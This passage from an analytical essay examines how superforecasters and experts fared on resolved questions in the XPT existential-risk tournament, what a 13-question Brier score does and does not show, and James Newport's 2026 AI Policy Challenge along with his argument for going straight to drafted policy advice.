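By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. A fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The groups had given these probabilities to what happened:

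| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters underestimated it more each time. The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives a factor of about 65 in the experts' favour. That would be strong evidence if the questions were independent, but the same progress in language models produced all four results, so the true factor is much smaller.

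Across all the subjects, though, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields, because expecting slow change made their forecasts worse on AI but better on climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did.

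The average individual in either group was also no more accurate than a simple formula that predicted no change, or another that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

These results weaken one argument for the low estimates, which is that superforecasters can be trusted on AI because they know how slowly technology usually moves. The superforecasters also stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so the 0.38% figure shows what they thought then.

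It is much less clear how far the estimate of catastrophe should rise. In the adversarial collaboration, learning about progress in most AI capabilities would have done little to change either side's forecast, and a model can win a mathematics medal without having any tendency to harm people. The institute also found no significant correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risk. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030 and includes whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% probability and experts 9%.

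### Why survival cannot settle the dispute

It is tempting to think that each year without a disaster proves the superforecasters right. To see how little it proves, suppose humanity reaches 2100 without going extinct because of AI. Superforecasters gave this a probability of 99.62% and experts gave it 97%, so the evidence favours the superforecasters by

(1 − 0.0038) / (1 − 0.03) = 0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

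Someone who initially thought the two forecasts were equally likely to be right would be only 50.7% confident in the lower one if humanity survived the century. To reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favor, they would have to see more than 110 independent worlds all survive. Survival until now is even weaker evidence, because most forecasts of extinction by 2030 were very low.

The question about AI catastrophe is only slightly more informative than the one about extinction. If no AI catastrophe happens by 2100, that favours the superforecasters by a factor of 0.9787 / 0.88, or about 1.11. An extinction would favour the experts by a factor of about eight, but nobody would be alive to update their views. Evidence that could change minds in time has to come from events that both sides link to the danger, such as METR's tests, and they disagree about how strong the link is.

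*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* treats this kind of problem as a reason for governments not to use the numbers. But a government that ignores them still has to treat the risk as large or small when it sets a budget. Karger defends publishing them because people in policy debates already rely on unstated estimates, and stating those estimates makes it easier to see where people disagree.

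### Story's objections and the XPT

Story was writing about organisations that run tournaments to help with their own decisions, so applying his objections to the XPT is an inference. His complaint that tournaments replace important questions with scoreable ones only partly fits, because the XPT did ask the important question, but nobody can score the answers in time to use them.

In March 2022, three months before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock called forecasting tournaments "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts of existential risk" in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They said this was because feedback on accuracy is slow and there is a lack of good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes.

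Story's remark that the Good Judgment Project was a study of people also applies to the XPT to some extent. The XPT's best-known result compares two kinds of forecaster, and the institute ran it partly to find out whether the two groups could persuade each other. The experts' dropout rate fits Story's view that most people don't enjoy forecasting. But the XPT also rewarded written reasons, and the follow-up let participants propose their own questions, both of which are close to what Story recommends.

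Story would presumably also ask whether anyone would act differently on 0.38% than on 3%. Some of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought not. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them wrote. When the XPT's organisers asked participants to divide an extra $10,000 among threats to humanity, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. A donor making that choice doesn't need to know which group is right, but a government considering a halt to AI development does. It would give up so much by halting that a 3% chance of extinction might justify the decision when a 0.38% chance would not.

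## The Swift Centre's forecasting record and AI policy work

Unlike the XPT's forecasts for 2100, some of the Swift Centre's forecasts have already resolved. In its review of 2025, the centre reported a Brier score of 0.115 on 13 resolved public forecasts. It did well on India and Pakistan, the H5N1 bird flu virus and oil, and badly on liquefied natural gas.

At least four of the 13 forecasts were on those subjects, none of which is AI. At most nine could have been about AI, which is too few to show how well the panel forecasts it. The score also leaves out client work, such as a project the centre lists for Google DeepMind.

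### What a score of 0.115 means

Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, so 0.115 looks good. A forecaster would get about the same score by giving 66% to everything that happened and 34% to everything that didn't.

But it is easy to beat a permanent 50% if most of the events on a list don't happen. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that only one of the 13 events had happened. Someone who said 10% every time, without reading the questions, would have scored

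(0.9² + 12 × 0.1²) / 13 ≈ 0.072

which is better than the centre's score. If two of the events had happened, the same person would have scored

(2 × 0.9² + 11 × 0.1²) / 13 ≈ 0.133

which is worse. Weather forecasters express this kind of comparison as a skill score, which is 1 minus the forecaster's score divided by the score of a simple rule. The centre's skill score would be about 14% if two events had happened and about minus 60% if only one had.

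These calculations assume that the centre counted only the error on "yes". If it used Brier's original formula, which doubles the score, the comparable figure would be about 0.058, and the centre would beat the 10% rule in both cases.

Luck also has a large effect on scores over 13 questions, even when skill stays the same. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of 13 unrelated events, there is a 25% chance that none of them happens, for a superb score of 0.01, and a 13% chance that three or more happen, for a score of 0.195 or worse.

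*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that a forecaster whose probabilities contain a lot of random error would beat a perfect forecaster by luck 24% of the time over 50 questions. A rough extrapolation to 13 questions gives about 36%.

Scores from different contests are hard to compare, even for one person. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective*, by a blogger who often enters forecasting contests, lists scores from 0.12 to 0.28. A score of 0.20 placed 17th out of 1,002 in one contest, while a better score of 0.17 placed 31st out of 842 in another. The blogger's 0.12, which placed 39th out of 2,983, is close to the Swift Centre's score, but the centre answered different questions, so it might have placed much higher or lower.

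One bad forecast can also dominate such a short list. The centre's squared errors add up to 13 × 0.115, or about 1.5. If it had given 90% to a gas-market event that didn't happen, that forecast alone would account for 0.81 of the total. Leaving it out would halve the published score, to 0.057.

The best comparison would be with other forecasters who answered the same 13 questions on the same days. Public forecasting sites and prediction markets can supply this for popular subjects such as the oil price. The comparison is harder for the work Story values most, because a question written for one client's decision usually has no counterpart on a public site. For those questions, the centre could record a simple baseline prediction before each forecast, such as one based on how often similar events happened in the past, and later publish scores for both.

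The Swift Centre has published forecasts since 2022, and UnHerd, a British online magazine, has an author page for the centre's panel. Scoring all the forecasts from those years would also give a much better idea of the panel's accuracy than scoring one year of them.

### The 2026 AI Policy Challenge

On 16 February 2026, James Newport, the centre's executive director, announced a competition called the AI Policy Challenge on the EA Forum, where he posts as JamesN. The centre's professional forecasters would supply five forecasts about AI, with detailed reasons, and entrants would turn one forecast into advice for a politician.

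The forecasts covered events in the following 18 to 24 months:

- whether the most capable AI models would pass certain thresholds of autonomy
- large changes to jobs in the UK's finance and IT sectors
- the risk that an "AI bubble" in the markets would burst
- decisions by G20 countries about weapons that can kill without a human in the loop
- biological threats that people create with help from large language models

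Entrants wrote as if advising a secretary of state, the minister who runs a UK government department. The centre gave them a four-page template modelled on the papers British officials write. They had to explain the background and offer up to three options, which could include doing nothing. For each option, they had to set out the costs, the risks and how the government would carry it out. Then they had to recommend one. They could disagree with the centre's forecast if they explained why.

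The centre received 29 submissions and put them on a public dashboard with the forecasts. The judges came from the UK and the US and had worked in energy, national security, the military, international affairs and AI policy. Newport announced the results on 29 April and picked out a few entries, including a doctrine for the UK's use of autonomous weapons, a proposal for a state programme of AI-enabled hacking, and an entry on how India should prepare for a crash in the market for AI chips.

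### Scoring the five AI forecasts

The five forecasts give the panel a chance to build a public record on AI. Most of that record won't be available until the window of 18 to 24 months from the announcement closes, between August 2027 and February 2028.

A score calculated before then could be badly misleading. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve to "yes" at any time, but it usually can't resolve to "no" until the deadline passes. Suppose the panel had given each of five events a 10% chance and one of them happened in 2026. Its score on resolved questions would be a dreadful 0.81. If the other four deadlines then passed without incident, the score would improve to

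(0.81 + 4 × 0.01) / 5 = 0.17

even though the panel had not changed a single forecast.

Forecasts on some of the subjects are also hard to score. Official statistics could show that the number of IT jobs in the UK had fallen, but not that AI was the cause. Forecasts about biological threats are even harder to score. One entry Newport picked out was about preventing deaths from an outbreak attributed to a language model. To settle a question like that, investigators would have to find out who caused the outbreak and whether a model gave them help they couldn't easily have found elsewhere.

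A Metaculus question from 2025 offers a rough outside comparison on autonomous weapons. The median forecast for when a G20 country will first deploy AI weapons that can kill without human approval was May 2031. The forecasters gave a 25% chance that this would happen by late April 2029, so at most 25% by early 2028, when the centre's window closes. But only 17 people had forecast, and the centre's topic was governments' decisions about such weapons. A government could approve a weapon years before its army has it, so a higher figure from the centre wouldn't necessarily mean that the two groups disagreed.

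Newport kept the questions fairly general so that entrants could take them in different directions. That suits a policy exercise, because an entrant worried about pensions and one worried about chip factories can both use a forecast of a market crash. But general questions also make people more likely to argue about whether the event happened.

Newport seems comfortable with that trade-off. In *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, an essay he published five days before the results, he complains that forecasters are obsessed with the wording of questions and pay too little attention to how the world works. One reader partly supported him for a different reason, and thought that spending more than about $100,000 on a forecast does little for its quality but makes the organisation feel a greater need to believe it. If so, forecasters who want to be useful should spend the extra money on helping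 clients use the forecast.

### Newport's case for drafted advice

Newport was a senior policy adviser at the Treasury, where he led the team handling the UK's economic and financial response to the war in Ukraine. He was later head of policy at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. His argument draws mainly on his time in government.

He thinks most AI policy papers review the technical risks, add some general suggestions and avoid the hard parts of carrying them out. The officials they are meant for may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. In Newport's experience, officials either don't read such papers or get no help from them with political and procedural obstacles.

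He describes how an idea normally gets through a central government. Somebody notices a problem, and campaigners, researchers or companies draw attention to it. Officials begin to monitor it and eventually tell their leaders, who ask for options. The officials write the options with a recommendation, a leader chooses one, and the officials carry it out. Newport says most AI safety work goes into noticing problems and publicizing them, whereas he has had great success by going straight to the written advice, or even to a draft law.

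He reasons that an idea can get lost or distorted whenever one group hands it to another. If an idea had a 70% chance of surviving each handover, it would have only a 12% chance of surviving all six between someone noticing a problem and the leader making a decision. A finished paper that goes straight to the leader goes through only one handover. The 70% is invented, but the example shows why someone with limited time might prefer to write the paper that the minister will read.

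Newport accepts that some research and publicity have to come first, because a minister who has never heard of a problem won't want three options for solving it. The drafted advice therefore still depends on other people's campaigning, and those campaigners deserve part of the credit for its success.

Skipping the officials also means skipping their checks on whether a proposal is legal, what it would cost, which other departments would object and whether somebody has already tried it. An outsider can fill in the same template without knowing any of this, and the more finished the draft looks, the more easily a hurried minister can miss what it leaves out.

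### Forecasts of what a policy would do

Newport says policy comes down to predicting what the future is likely to be and how much a policy would change it. He complains that reports rarely spell out either prediction, so the writer and the decision maker can easily misunderstand each other.

The centre's panel supplied the prediction about the future, and the entrants had to work out the effect of their policies themselves. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a market crash that would cost the country £10 billion, and a precaution costs £500 million. If the precaution lowers the chance of a crash to 18%, it saves

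(0.20 − 0.18) × £10 billion = £200 million

on average, which is less than it costs. If it lowers the chance to 10%, it saves £1 billion and is well worth buying. The forecast of 20% is the same in both cases, and the decision depends on an estimate that the professional forecasters never made.

The judges could say whether an entrant's estimate was plausible, but like any conditional forecast, it can't be fully scored against events. The panel could also have taken the best few entries and forecast the same events again, assuming the minister had followed the advice. That would have been closer to the conditional questions in Story's remedy for tournaments, and it would have shown whether experienced forecasters thought the winning policies would work.

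Newport also wants organisations to decide in advance what probability would make them act. In the market example, a minister might agree to buy the precaution if the forecast rises above a set figure. The minister then doesn't have to interpret every new number, and can't as easily explain away an unwelcome one. But this works only if somebody has first estimated what the precaution would achieve.

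### Whether the advice reached anyone

When Newport announced the results, he said the centre would work with the top entrants to get their advice to the relevant decision makers. It also planned to put them in touch with organisations that might want to hire policy advisers. There is no public sign that any of the 29 submissions has since reached a minister or changed a policy, though one may have, since governments seldom say where an idea came from.

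Newport's evidence for his method is mostly his own experience, and he cites no law or decision that came from one of his drafts. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* calls for much stronger evidence. It argues that animal campaigners can point to hundreds of millions of hens outside cages, and a malaria charity to about 200,000 lives saved, while forecasters can show very little evidence of better decisions. That is a harsh standard for a competition that ended in April, but a fair one for the claim that going straight to drafted advice works better than the alternatives.

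Newport's success is also harder to interpret because, by his own account, think tanks often owe their influence to powerful friends rather than to good reports. His example is the Centre for Policy Studies, which he says has written the same kind of report for years but has far more influence when its friends in the Conservative Party are in government. Newport, a former Treasury adviser, has contacts too. If ministers read his drafts because they know him, a newcomer who copies the format may have no influence. To find out, the Swift Centre could send similar advice to comparable officials, some through a personal contact and some without, and later ask whether they had used it.

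The competition also had a more modest aim, which it may have met. Newport helps to run courses on AI safety, and he says the most common problem for people who finish them, including experienced diplomats and defence specialists, is what to do next. He thinks funders pay for plenty of training and too few jobs. He says that with $10 million he could build a team of 30 to 50 people working directly on advocacy, communications or threat analysis. He would benefit from such a grant. But the competition did make 29 pieces of work public, and an employer can judge a candidate better from a finished policy paper than from a course certificate.

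### Story on AI policy

Story does not seem to have published any commentary on AI policy. Newport made the case for drafted advice. Story founded the centre, but this doesn't show that he agrees with Newport's argument or with the views of Newport's earlier employer on superintelligence.

Story and Newport agree that forecasters should work closely with decision-makers, but they describe the value of forecasting differently. Story relayed Dominic Cummings's praise for explanations that were "not forecasting", and Newport replies that such explanations are forecasting. Newport thinks Cummings had no use for a probability alone but needed the forecasters' reasoning about causes and effects, and that a forecast includes both.

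This disagreement is partly about a word, but Newport also has a practical reason for keeping the two together. He thinks scoring forecasters for accuracy discourages them from bending their advice to serve other purposes. But the score covers only the probability, so a panel could give a market crash the right probability for the wrong reasons. A minister who relied on those reasons might then choose a precaution that did nothing.
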